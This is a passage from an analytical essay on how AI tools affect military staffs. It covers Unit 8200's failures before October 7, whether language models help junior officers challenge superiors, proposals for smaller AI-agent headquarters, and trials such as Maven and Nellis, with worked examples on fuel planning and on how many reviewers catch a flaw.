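So the loss of the bypass could have mattered, and AI could have contributed to that loss. But AI is much less likely to have been the main cause, because people with no connection to it were also disbelieved. The two former commanders called it "a significant reason", a more careful claim than some headlines attributed to them.

### What the army's inquiries found

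*Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports that the army admitted a "complete failure" when it published its first findings in February 2025. According to a summary by the Center for Israel Education, the findings included overreliance on technological surveillance, underestimation of Hamas and the lack of any serious internal review of assessments. Technological surveillance covers cameras and sensors as well as AI.

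A panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired major general, then reviewed the army's inquiries. It submitted its findings to the defence minister in November 2025, according to Lappin, in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, and named six causes:

- a mistaken conception of Hamas
- an intelligence failure
- neglect of Jericho Wall
- a flawed organisational culture
- a gap between the threats the army defined and its response to them
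- bad decisions on the night before the attack

AI isn't among them. According to Israel National News, the panel also concluded that the army had not lacked intelligence, and that professional analysis of it could have led to an alert.

This is weaker evidence against the AI explanation than it first seems. According to Ynet, the panel graded 25 of the army's inquiries and rated the one on coordination among intelligence units, including Unit 8200, as partial or lacking in conclusions. That inquiry was the one most likely to have found any effect of the reorganisation on analysts. "A flawed organisational culture" could also describe a unit that had stopped listening to its analysts, whatever the reason.

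Another explanation, which a former commander of Unit 8200 gives in Lappin's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7*, is that Israel had no central mechanism for raising an alert. Amidror's court defence gives some idea of what this meant in practice. He said that warning of war wasn't the job of divisional intelligence, while the army insisted that he led all intelligence work in his sector. When officers disagree about whose job it is to give a warning, an analyst can alert all of them without any of them acting.

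### After the attack

Sariel announced his resignation in September 2024. He accepted responsibility for his unit's part, but wrote that the whole political and military system had failed to piece together the information it had. Ynet's *October 7 was not an accident* reports that he said "I failed" at his farewell and invited the audience to read a 148-page report on the unit's mistakes.

Ynet's *Man replaced by machine*, citing three sources from the Post investigation, reports that the unit has since recruited more Arabic speakers, some specifically to evaluate and criticise its AI systems. This gives people with the older language skill a recognised reason to contradict the software. Their influence will depend on whether their criticism reaches the commanders who use the results or only the engineers.

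Staff in Unit 8200 have plenty to criticise, because the unit kept using AI. Its newer Arabic chatbot sometimes failed to recognise modern slang and occasionally returned pictures of pipes when users asked for guns, according to intelligence officers quoted by Al-Quds (2025). One officer said colleagues who knew the dialects had to review and correct the chatbot's work. Two others said it still made research much faster.

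On 4 October 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave V a certificate of appreciation in front of the army's senior officers. Fabian's *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7* reports that Zamir told the officers not to allow "a culture of pleasing" or the suppression of critical thinking. The army also wants to make issuing warnings the core mission of the intelligence directorate.

It is fairly easy to give an award to someone whose warning proved right. Junior analysts would learn more if the army honoured someone for a serious, well-argued warning that turned out to be false, since they can't know in advance whether their own warnings will prove right. In August 2026 the October Council, which represents survivors, bereaved families and released hostages, published a report based on accounts from soldiers, border observers and security officials. The report said that personnel were still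 afraid to raise warnings (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*).

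## Whether language models help junior officers challenge seniors

V found the plan, translated it and put her warning in writing before Unit 8200 had its chatbot. Most junior officers who doubt a plan have only a suspicion and a few hours, and don't know whether any manual supports them. A language model could help them turn that suspicion into an argument.

### What a captain can do in an evening

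A language model can let a junior officer prepare an alternative to a plan without asking anybody's permission. For example, a captain might decide at seven in the evening that a plan is wrong, with the decision briefing at eight the next morning. He would otherwise need someone in operations to work out new timings and someone in intelligence to assess how the enemy might respond to them. Either could refuse, and either might mention it to his boss. With a model, he can search the doctrine, ask which of the plan's assumptions matter most, and have a full alternative estimate by midnight.

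The Army already has a modest version of this for recruiters. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot based on approved Army guidance that recruiters use to look up which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it. An Army IT specialist says it reduces the demands on senior recruiters and station commanders. It presumably also makes new recruiters less dependent on what their seniors remember of the rules or choose to tell them.

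A captain who relies on a language model instead of asking other officers for help may bring a better paper to the briefing but have no allies. Those officers might have told him beforehand that he was wrong, or agreed with him and supported him there.

### The Procter and Gamble experiment

The idea that AI narrows the gap between less and more experienced workers is central to the case for empowerment. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In mid-2024, the participants spent a day developing ideas for their own business units. They worked either alone or in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Experts scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or whether they had used AI.

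One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher (about 9.6 per cent), pairs without AI scored 0.24 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher.

Some participants developed new products as a core part of their job, and others did so less often. The table splits the average scores by this experience. Zero is the average for everyone who worked alone without AI. A pair counts as experienced if at least one member was.

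| | Less experienced | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pair, no AI | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Alone with AI | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Pair with AI | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Experienced and less experienced people did equally well when working alone without AI, so there was no gap for AI to narrow. With AI, the experienced group did slightly better, though that difference could easily be chance. AI did close the gap between a less experienced person working alone and a pair that included an experienced colleague, since both scored 0.32. Dell’Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can substitute for the guidance such a colleague provides, which they say extends earlier research on individual workers.

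That is good news for a captain with no expert to ask, but experience with a task isn't the same as seniority. The participants who worked alone had been with the company for about twelve years on average, and none of them had to persuade a boss. The evaluators also didn't know who wrote each proposal, whereas a commander knows whose paper he is reading.

AI users were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Everyone first wrote five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for AI users and 20 per cent for a random choice. The ideas AI users picked were still better on average, because all five were better to begin with. A captain with five objections has less room for error, because if he opens with a weak one, the commander may stop listening before he gets to the one that matters.

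Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI reduced dominance within the pairs, which is the result most relevant to hierarchy. Without AI, the pairs' proposals tended to be either technical or commercial, probably depending on which partner had more influence. With AI, the proposals were spread more evenly between the two.

However, the quieter partner may not have gained any influence. People who worked alone with AI also produced balanced proposals, so the model may have supplied the missing viewpoint. In a headquarters, an operations officer could get a passable logistics paragraph from a model and feel that he had consulted logistics. The plan would be more balanced, but he would have even less reason to include the logistics captain in planning.

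### Two captains at the Pentagon

Some junior specialists have gained standing. In May 2026 the Pentagon's AI office set up the GenAI.mil Task Force to speed up the use of its AI portal, and chose Captains Ryan Hetrick of the Army and Anthony McHugh of the Air Force to lead it. Captains in those services rank three grades below a colonel. Collins (2026) reports in *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* that the task force is part of a 180-day pilot and embeds technical experts in operational units.

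Both captains are experienced. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, reports that Hetrick led AI integration for US Cyber Command for a year and a half, and that McHugh has served for more than 13 years and has a master's degree in econometrics. Their people have worked inside the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, where the Pentagon says they aimed to cut some tasks from days to minutes.

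The job lets them watch how a corps staff works and build software that changes it. The Pentagon has also mandated the use of GenAI.mil, so a colonel who sends them away may have to explain why. But Collins does not say they can make a unit keep a tool, let alone overrule its plans, and a staff that dislikes the arrangement could wait out the 180 days.

The captains are also helping with something senior leaders already want. According to MeriTalk, Hetrick said in November 2026 that his team and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had built an AI agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. These are his own figures. If they are right, he successfully challenged a procedure, but few commanders would want to keep one that took 85 hours longer. A commander may be much less grateful to a captain who finds a flaw in the commander's own plan.

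The task force's influence may last longer through the people it recruits. After building the agent, Hetrick's team enlisted the unit's cyber officers to help spread its use. Those officers now have knowledge their seniors want, and they will remain in the unit after the task force leaves.

### Seniors have the same tools

GenAI.mil is open to all three million of the department's military, civilian and contractor personnel (Collins, 2026, *Air Force Replaces Legacy AI Tools With GenAI.mil*). By September 2026, it had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two-thirds of those eligible, too many for the users to be mostly junior.

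People use the portal unevenly, though. Major Christopher Clark, who leads on AI for the Marine Corps, said in July that some Marines "just jump in and use it" while others are very hesitant, according to MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*. An industry adviser says in the same article that the department has used its AI agents for paperwork and kept them away from operational decisions. So a captain who has taught himself to test a war plan with a model may be better at this than his major for now.

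The major can catch up in using the models, or he can order another captain to use them for him. An operations officer who wants to defend his plan could assign three captains, each with a model, to work on the rebuttal, while the objector has to work alone in his own time. Both sides can also try several of the portal's models to look for a second opinion that suits them.

### The reputational cost of using AI

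A junior officer who uses AI to support an objection may also lose credibility for doing so. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four online experiments with more than 4,400 participants. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments in detail.

In one study, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone they had used it. In another, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the others. The employee's age made no difference, so a young captain can't count on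 being judged less harshly because people expect someone his age to use such tools.

In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as managers hiring someone for a task, and their pay depended on how well that person did. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily.

*Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of computer code. Reviewers who believed that the code's author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

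A 9 per cent penalty wouldn't defeat a good argument, but it could matter for a captain whom the commander barely knows. It probably matters less for a captain with an established reputation. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker when evaluators know the person, since the evaluators in her study were judging strangers.

The penalty also depends on the task. In the fourth experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either manual or digital work. When the task was digital and clearly suited to AI, the penalty disappeared, and people rated AI users as slightly better suited to it. Checking a fuel table is that sort of task, but writing a rival plan for a brigade might not be, because many officers regard that as the part of the job that requires judgement.

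Widespread use should weaken the stigma too. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people react to coworkers' AI-assisted performance, argues that whether a coworker uses AI becomes a weaker cue as the tools become standard. In a department where two million people log in within a week, admitting to using AI may soon be as unremarkable as admitting to using a spreadsheet. Until then, a captain has some reason to hide the model's part in his work. If he hides it and the commander asks how he reached a figure that the model supplied, he may lose far more than 9 per cent of his credibility.

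### Juniors as teachers

Seniors often ask the youngest person in the office about new technology. Katherine Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues tested how well that works for generative AI in a study with Boston Consulting Group. In mid-2023, they interviewed 78 junior consultants who had recently used GPT-4 on a business problem in an experiment. According to VentureBeat's *Harvard, MIT and Wharton research reveals pitfalls of relying on junior staff*, the researchers asked the consultants how they would ease their managers' worries about the technology's risks, and the answers went against what experts recommended at the time.

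According to MIT Sloan, the researchers call these answers "novice AI risk mitigation tactics" and attribute them partly to a shallow understanding of the technology. Warwick Business School, where one of the researchers works, instead recommends company-wide measures, such as a library of effective prompts, a way to report incidents, and work with developers on the quality of a system's data. Neither a junior consultant nor a captain on a brigade staff can arrange most of these.

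The consultants had no technical training in AI, and GPT-4 was only a few months old. Captains have had three more years to learn, and the interviews recorded what juniors would advise, not how often the advice failed. But the study identifies a real danger for a junior officer who objects. He may know a lot about fuel but little about when the model invents numbers. If he assures the commander that the tool is reliable and somebody then finds a mistake in the next table, the commander may discard his correct finding too.

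### A plan that outruns its fuel

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a logistics captain on a brigade staff has a draft order sending 300 vehicles 120 kilometres in two days. The brigade can count on 100,000 litres of fuel. Each vehicle burns an average of 2 litres per kilometre, so the order's fuel table shows a need for 72,000 litres, with 28,000 to spare.

The captain asks a model to check the table's assumptions. Among several complaints that turn out to be trivial, the model points out that the table counts only driving. Military vehicles also burn fuel while standing still, because the crews need power for radios and sights. The full sum is

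fuel needed = vehicles × (kilometres × litres per kilometre + idling hours × litres per hour)

If each vehicle idles for 12 hours at 10 litres an hour, the brigade needs 300 × (240 + 120) = 108,000 litres, which is 8,000 more than it has.

The tool has helped a great deal so far. The captain might have found the omission himself, but perhaps not at nine at night with four other annexes to read. The model can also work out the figure that the dispute depends on. The fuel lasts if the vehicles idle for no more than about 9.3 hours, so the captain only needs to find out how long they will idle.

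The model's figure of 12 hours is only a typical idling time, and nobody should stop a brigade on that basis. So the captain phones the maintenance sergeants in two battalions, who tell him that the vehicles idled for 11 to 13 hours over a similar distance in the last exercise. This is now his best evidence, and he got it because the sergeants know him and answer his calls at ten at night.

Classification is also an obstacle. GenAI.mil is authorised for controlled unclassified information, and a real operation order is normally classified. Outside an exercise, the captain would need a model on a classified network, or would have to check the arithmetic with the places and dates removed. Even then he should be careful, because a finding such as "this brigade will run dry on the second afternoon" would be useful to an enemy. A software company's sales executive quoted by MeriTalk gives the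 example of an AI system that combines maintenance, supply and deployment data, each properly protected, and produces an assessment, found in none of the sources, of which units are vulnerable.

Next the captain needs to propose a remedy. The model quickly drafts three: shorten the advance, bring up one more tanker carrying 10,000 litres, or order crews to switch off their engines at long halts. The tanker would cover the shortfall with 2,000 litres left over, but it belongs to the division, and a captain can't order the division to send it.

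By eleven the captain has a one-page paper, but whether it goes further depends on his section head, a major who approved the original table that afternoon. Taking it forward would mean admitting that he missed something. The major might do so gladly, or he might run the same sum with 8 hours of idling, get 96,000 litres and tell the captain to go to bed. His arithmetic would be as sound as the captain's. The sergeants' figures should settle the matter, but only if the major is willing to look at them.

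Suppose a captain has used a language model to help him prepare a paper on fuel. The paper goes to the executive officer, who decides whether fuel gets two minutes at the briefing or a line in the annex. If the operations officer says at the briefing that crews will switch off their engines, the captain may have to tell a room full of his seniors that the crews left them running last time. The model has made him surer of his facts and given him a short answer, but it hasn't changed who writes his evaluation, and he still has to judge whether speaking is worth the risk. If he mentions the model, somebody may also treat the objection as the software's and not his.

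The commander could still go ahead, and he might be right to, because surprise may be worth the risk of stopping 8,000 litres short. If he says so, orders engines off at every halt and asks the division for the tanker, the captain has been heard even though the advance goes ahead. If the major doesn't pass the paper on, the commander will still believe he has 28,000 litres to spare, even though the captain has made a better argument than he could have written a few years ago.

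Better language models could make it harder for junior officers to get a hearing. If twenty captains can each write an alternative estimate in an evening, the executive officer may read only the ones from officers he already trusts. A newly arrived captain with time to write one would then be no better off than before, unless someone senior to him had a reason to read it.

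## Smaller and flatter headquarters

An executive officer who can't read papers from twenty captains would have fewer to read if the headquarters had only four. Armies wanted smaller headquarters long before they had language models, and the models now make the idea look more practical. But each post an army removes may have belonged to someone who would have noticed a flaw in a plan, or to someone who would have kept a warning about it from reaching the commander.

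### Drones, meetings and money

A big headquarters is easy to find. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) opens with an image of the electronic emissions from a brigade training at Fort Irwin, with the command posts in bright red. Benjamin Jensen, who wrote the article and worked on the Unified Command Plan experiment, cites the "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine as a warning of what artillery, missiles and drones can do to a headquarters that stays in one place. A smaller staff needs less equipment, gives off fewer signals and can move more easily.

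An army can also keep the whole staff and spread it over several sites, but then some officers are not in the room where the plan is made. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) quotes an account of a division whose main command post could outpace the supply and protection staff in its satellite posts. A logistics officer who joins by radio after the others have drawn up the plan will find it harder to change. AI may also cancel some of the protection gained by spreading out. If the model runs on distant servers, the headquarters has to transmit to use it, and loses the tool when the enemy jams the link.

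Large staffs also spend a lot of time keeping their own sections informed. If every section has to coordinate with every other, a staff with n sections has this many pairs to keep in step:

n(n − 1) / 2

The nine numbered sections of a large joint headquarters form 36 pairs that may need to coordinate, and a tenth section adds nine more. An essay in War on the Rocks describes the same problem with specialities such as cyber and space, which bring real expertise but also more people to consult.

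*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a much larger reduction, tested at the Army's staff college. The experiment compared a traditional staff of 14 students with two students using AI agents on the mission analysis step of planning. Going from 14 people to two cuts the number of pairs who may need to coordinate from 91 to one, but it also leaves no other person to catch a task in the order that both have missed.

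Governments also cut headquarters to save money. In 2013, during a budget squeeze, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered a 20 per cent cut in the budgets of the Pentagon's main headquarters, though no language model could then have done their staffs' work.

### Three staffs designed around AI

In a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jensen and Strohmeyer propose three replacements for the current staff system, which they trace back to Napoleon. All three use AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through a series of steps with little supervision. The designs differ in how many people remain and what those people do.

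The Networked Staff keeps the familiar sections, such as intelligence and logistics, but makes them much smaller and gives each its own agent. A few intelligence officers work with their agent to estimate what the enemy might do. The estimate goes straight to the agent for artillery and missiles, which picks areas to target and checks them against the available ammunition. Officers review what the agents produce before it reaches the commander. An intelligence officer can still object within his own field, but other agents may already have built on the estimate he wants to correct.

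The Relational Staff has the fewest people. Clusters of agents, each covering all the staff's functions, write whole plans within seconds, and a human "switcher", probably the commander, chooses among them. He might tell one cluster to plan a defence and another to plan an early strike to disrupt the enemy's attack. This gives him rival plans, but without the officers who would have argued for them. Jensen and Strohmeyer suggest that the clusters could also draw on the commander's own reference library, including his written views on how to fight his unit. He might then choose among several plans that all start from his opinions. Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that the design depends on a commander with enough experience and judgement to ask the right questions.

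The Adaptive Staff is larger than the Relational Staff and smaller than the Networked Staff. Its members work with planning agents that draw on doctrine and military history. Operations agents then adjust the plans to the latest information on supplies, readiness and the enemy, and the staff revises them again. Because no plan is ever final, mistakes are easier to correct. But it is also harder to know when to object, since there may be no decision briefing and no finished paper to refuse to endorse.

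The researchers tested all three designs with language models, not with working staffs. They assembled more than 200 texts on staff history, American and Chinese doctrine, and the sociologists whose theories inspired the designs. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini used these texts to develop the designs and list their strengths and weaknesses. The models then scored how well each design would cope with a Chinese blockade, a campaign of missile strikes and a landing. In three workshops in the winter of 2024, groups of about ten officers discussed what the models had written.

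| Average score | Blockade | Missile strikes | Landing | Overall, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |

The Relational Staff scored highest in the landing scenario, although the report's key findings list the Adaptive Staff as highest in every scenario. At least one of the Adaptive Staff's figures must also be wrong, because its three scenario scores average 4.23, not the published 4.39. The other two designs' scenario scores average to their published totals. With 4.23, the Adaptive Staff would still come first, but its lead would shrink from 0.49 to 0.33.

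A larger problem is that the scores don't measure how a staff would perform. Each design received 90 scores, but all came from three models answering the same prompts repeatedly, so more runs would only measure more precisely how those models rate a description. The models also scored only the new designs, not the existing staff system, so the scores don't support the report's claim that smaller staffs produced more workable options faster than larger ones.

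In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results illustrative and mainly recommend several years of wargames that pit different staff designs against each other. They concede that AI agents could eliminate much of the learning that comes from officers planning together. The study also had backers with a stake in the subject. The paper discloses that the Pentagon's AI office supported it, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose Donovan platform the researchers used.

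### Twenty people and two thousand

Advocates of smaller staffs often cite the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which is said to have done with 20 people what took 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco writes that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, matched the performance of the 2003 cell for urgent targets, which many people consider the most efficient in American military history. The 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

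Probasco gives no footnote for this comparison and no measure of performance, so readers can't tell whether the two cells handled similar numbers of targets or made similar numbers of mistakes. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, while the corps was running an exercise. She relies largely on unattributed interviews and on one exercise that her team watched in June 2023.

The two headcounts may not measure the same thing either. "Benefitted from" suggests that many of the 2,000 worked outside the cell and supported it. The corps also had outside support, including from at least 21 software and AI companies. If, for example, its 20 people relied on another 480 analysts and engineers elsewhere, the ratio would be four to one, not a hundred to one.

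AI may account for only part of whatever the corps saved. Maven also gave the corps direct access to satellite data and replaced a manual approval process with a digital one, which ordinary software could do. A targeting cell also has a narrower job than a planning staff. It finds targets, gets approval to strike them and assigns them to firing units, but it doesn't make planning decisions such as which road a brigade should take.

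Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. Twenty people sharing that work equally would have 72 seconds for each decision, or 36 seconds if a second person had to check it. An officer could hardly explain a doubt in that time, let alone investigate it.

### Plans in under a minute

The other often-quoted figure comes from a 2025 Air Force trial that a unit from Nellis Air Force Base ran in downtown Las Vegas. The original report is *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs. Six industry teams and one Air Force team, helped by American, Canadian and British operators, built software to plan operations such as a bomber mission, with a route, refuelling and protection from air defences. The software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's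 plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

This compares the best software with typical people. Luck alone can make the best of several tools look better than it is. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans and had an 85 per cent chance of getting each one right, the top scorer would average about 93 per cent. Henley calls the results initial and doesn't say how many plans there were or how they were rated. So luck may have raised the winner's score a little or a lot, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97 and 48.

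According to War on the Rocks, the winning tool's vendor had put the data into a consistent format, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before the software started. In a headquarters, the staff would have to do that work, probably while new and contradictory reports were coming in. The trial's simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, became more confident in the tools but described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions" that people still had to build on.

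An earlier trial in the same series, held in the summer of 2025, was less favorable to the software. Teams had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. The software generated ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, a 400-fold difference in speed per option (Breaking Defense, 2025). But Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that not all of the software's options would work. For example, it might choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people.

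Generating options faster also creates more work for whoever has to check them. In that earlier trial, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to check one vendor's answers to one problem. The software could discard most of them first, but the officer would then have to trust that it had discarded the right ones.

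### Arithmetic, maps and memory

The Army War College has tested language models in planning exercises and is much less enthusiastic. In late May 2025 its wargamers used Donovan in a weeklong game at the secret level and identified three critical deficits, according to *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that when the college worked with theatre-level staff officers, it found that language models couldn't calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or reliably remember anything beyond their context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. They conclude that agents built on such models don't yet justify a major reorganisation of staffs.

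In another War College game, on 18 July 2025, a team used Donovan running GPT-4o and asked it for solutions as soon as the rules allowed. Its first plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

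In their other example, a crisis exercise earlier that month, students had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber attack. Neither the students nor the model brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf blame the way language models work, arguing that a model can't suggest something new without a precedent. But the students missed Taiwan too, so the example doesn't show a difference between machine and human reasoning. The lead facilitator noticed the omission, having seen other students leave Taiwan out since it faded from the news. A headquarters that wants to become smaller would be unwise to cut people with that kind of experience. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal.

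Newer models have changed part of this. They are far better at mathematics than GPT-4o and can take in much more text at once. A staff can also tell a model to calculate from set tables instead of from memory, as students learned to do in a staff-college wargame in November 2025 (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

However, a model that does better on mathematics tests may still plan a road march incorrectly. Nearly a year after the War College's game in May 2025, the brigade at Fort Polk was still correcting its tools' time and distance calculations, and its commander still thought they handled terrain badly. The brigade may not have had the best models available. A tool that accepts longer inputs may also still lack the commander's reason for rejecting a route days earlier, unless someone has recorded it where the tool can find it.

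A fair test would repeat the same games with a current model and with the same resources missing. It should also measure how long players take to notice a mistake, because a better model will make fewer mistakes but its users may become slower to catch the ones that remain.

### Twelve reviewers or four

Removing posts reduces the number of people who might catch those mistakes. Suppose each officer who reviews a plan has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a particular flaw, and half of those who spot it say so. Each then has a 15 per cent chance of both spotting and voicing it. With n reviewers, the chance that at least one does is

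1 − (1 − 0.15)ⁿ

In an illustrative case, twelve reviewers catch a flaw 86 per cent of the time, and four catch it 48 per cent of the time. A staff that cuts reviewers can lose a lot of protection even when no single reviewer seems important.

The four reviewers could make up some of the loss by speaking more freely. If everyone who spotted the flaw mentioned it, they would catch it 76 per cent of the time. To match the original twelve, each would need about a 39 per cent chance of both spotting and voicing it, more than two and a half times the original rate.

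The formula assumes that each officer catches or misses the flaw independently of the others. Real staffs break this assumption in at least two ways. Officers who see their colleagues stay silent may do the same, and officers who all read the same AI-drafted summary can't spot a problem if the summary leaves out the fact that would reveal it.

Suppose the summary hides half of all flaws from everybody, and each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of catching any of the others. Each person still catches 15 per cent of flaws on average, but twelve reviewers together catch only 49 per cent, and four catch 38 per cent. Cutting eight people lowers the catch rate by 11 percentage points instead of 38, because the larger staff was already catching far fewer flaws than it appeared to. A commander could wrongly conclude that reviewers add little, when the summary should be fixed first.

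### Fewer people in between

A smaller headquarters may also have fewer layers, so fewer people have to pass on a warning. In this example, the large staff combines any objections into one warning, which three superiors have to pass on before the commander hears it. In the small staff, only one superior has to pass it on. The table shows how often a warning would reach the commander, using the original figures of 86 and 48 per cent.

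| Chance that each superior passes it on | Twelve reviewers, three superiors | Four reviewers, one superior |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 43% |
| 75% | 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 11% | 24% |

The large staff does better when each superior passes on more than about three-quarters of the warnings he hears, and the small staff does better below that rate. An army that cuts the reviewers but keeps all three superiors has fewer people to catch errors and just as many who can block a warning. At the rate in the table's bottom row, a warning then has only a 6 per cent chance of getting through.

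Direct contact can help juniors raise problems. During the development of Maven, soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and Probasco reports that they could work on the problem with the developers. They didn't have to persuade several offices to forward a complaint, although they also weren't contradicting a general's plan.

Jensen and Strohmeyer say the Networked Staff could fundamentally alter rank structures in headquarters, but removing a layer doesn't make the remaining officers equal in rank. A captain who used to brief a major may now brief the colonel, who has more influence over his career and whom he may find more intimidating. In a team of four, everyone also knows who objected. The major might have blocked the captain's objection, but he might also have improved it and defended it in the meeting.

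### Keeping the people who can challenge the machine

The 2026 proposal in War on the Rocks would shrink the staff by cutting most deeply among people who produce information and least among those with the expertise to challenge it. Cuts would start with routine work such as collecting data and assembling briefings. They could extend to combining intelligence and keeping running estimates up to date, though the essay acknowledges that these tasks involve interpretation. The remaining officers would spend more time questioning analysis and less time writing it. The essay proposes testing this in one designated headquarters.

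This proposal is more sensible than cutting every section by the same percentage. It would keep people like the section chiefs at Fort Polk, who could correct the tools' drafts because they knew what an order should contain. It would also keep some spare capacity, because a staff with only one supply expert would struggle if that person died or the network failed. The essay warns that an enemy could use decoys and false signals to mislead a headquarters that has cut too many of its analysts.

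Officers who produce information often also challenge it. A logistics captain who updates a fuel table may discover through that work that it ignores idling. If software takes over the updates, the headquarters could classify him as a producer and remove him, and nobody else may know enough about the brigade's trucks to question the software's figures. Before cutting a post, a headquarters could check who found the errors in its last few plans, because job titles won't show this.

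A major can challenge an intelligence estimate partly because he wrote dozens of them as a lieutenant and a captain. If an army cuts the junior posts where officers learn to write estimates, it can rely on its existing majors for some years, but their replacements may have mostly read estimates written by machines. Training could replace some of that practice, but it would use up some of the savings from cutting the posts.

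The proposal could also make the staff more senior on average. Officers might then defer less, since two majors may argue more freely than a captain and a major. But the staff would have fewer of the junior officers who talk to sergeants and know which vehicles broke down last week.

### Separating AI from other cuts

A headquarters that shrinks after buying AI may have shrunk for other reasons. In an April 2025 directive, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to merge several headquarters and to introduce AI-driven command and control in its theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027. Merging two headquarters removes duplicate posts whether or not either one uses AI. The following month he ordered a cut of at least 20 per cent in active-duty four-star posts, although language models had not taken over the work of those generals and admirals.

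An army should count a staff reduction as AI-related only if it can show that software was already doing the work before the posts were cut, and that the work hasn't moved to contractors or another headquarters. The best-known examples of AI in staffs don't meet this test. XVIII Airborne Corps ran an exercise with a cell of 20 people, but that doesn't show that it abolished 1,980 posts. The Nellis trial compared plans, not headquarters of different sizes. The Modern War Institute account describes a brigade that wrote its orders faster, but the captains used the time they saved and didn't propose cutting their own posts.

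Israel's Unit 8200 comes closer, because it reportedly cut Arabic specialists as it turned to engineers and AI. But Israeli intelligence was also reducing its coverage of Gaza for other reasons, so AI may explain only some of the cuts.

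## What AI does to mission command

Mission command leaves subordinates free to choose how to achieve a stated purpose. A headquarters that has cut its staff may leave more decisions to the units below it, as mission command calls for, because it has too few people to make them all. But it can also use AI to make more of those decisions itself, which is what many officers who write about AI fear.

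### Why armies began to delegate

Mission command dates back to the Prussian military reforms of the nineteenth century. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* attributes its development largely to technology, which let armies move too fast, over too much ground, for one commander to direct a whole battle. The paper quotes the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described the German version as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve his superior's intent and the superior agrees to give him wide freedom in how he does it.

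The US Army adopted mission command in stages. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, describe how generals after the Second World War studied the way outnumbered German units had fought on the Eastern Front. Interest revived after centralised control failed to keep pace with events in Iraq and Afghanistan, and in 2012 the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Martin Dempsey, published a white paper on mission command.

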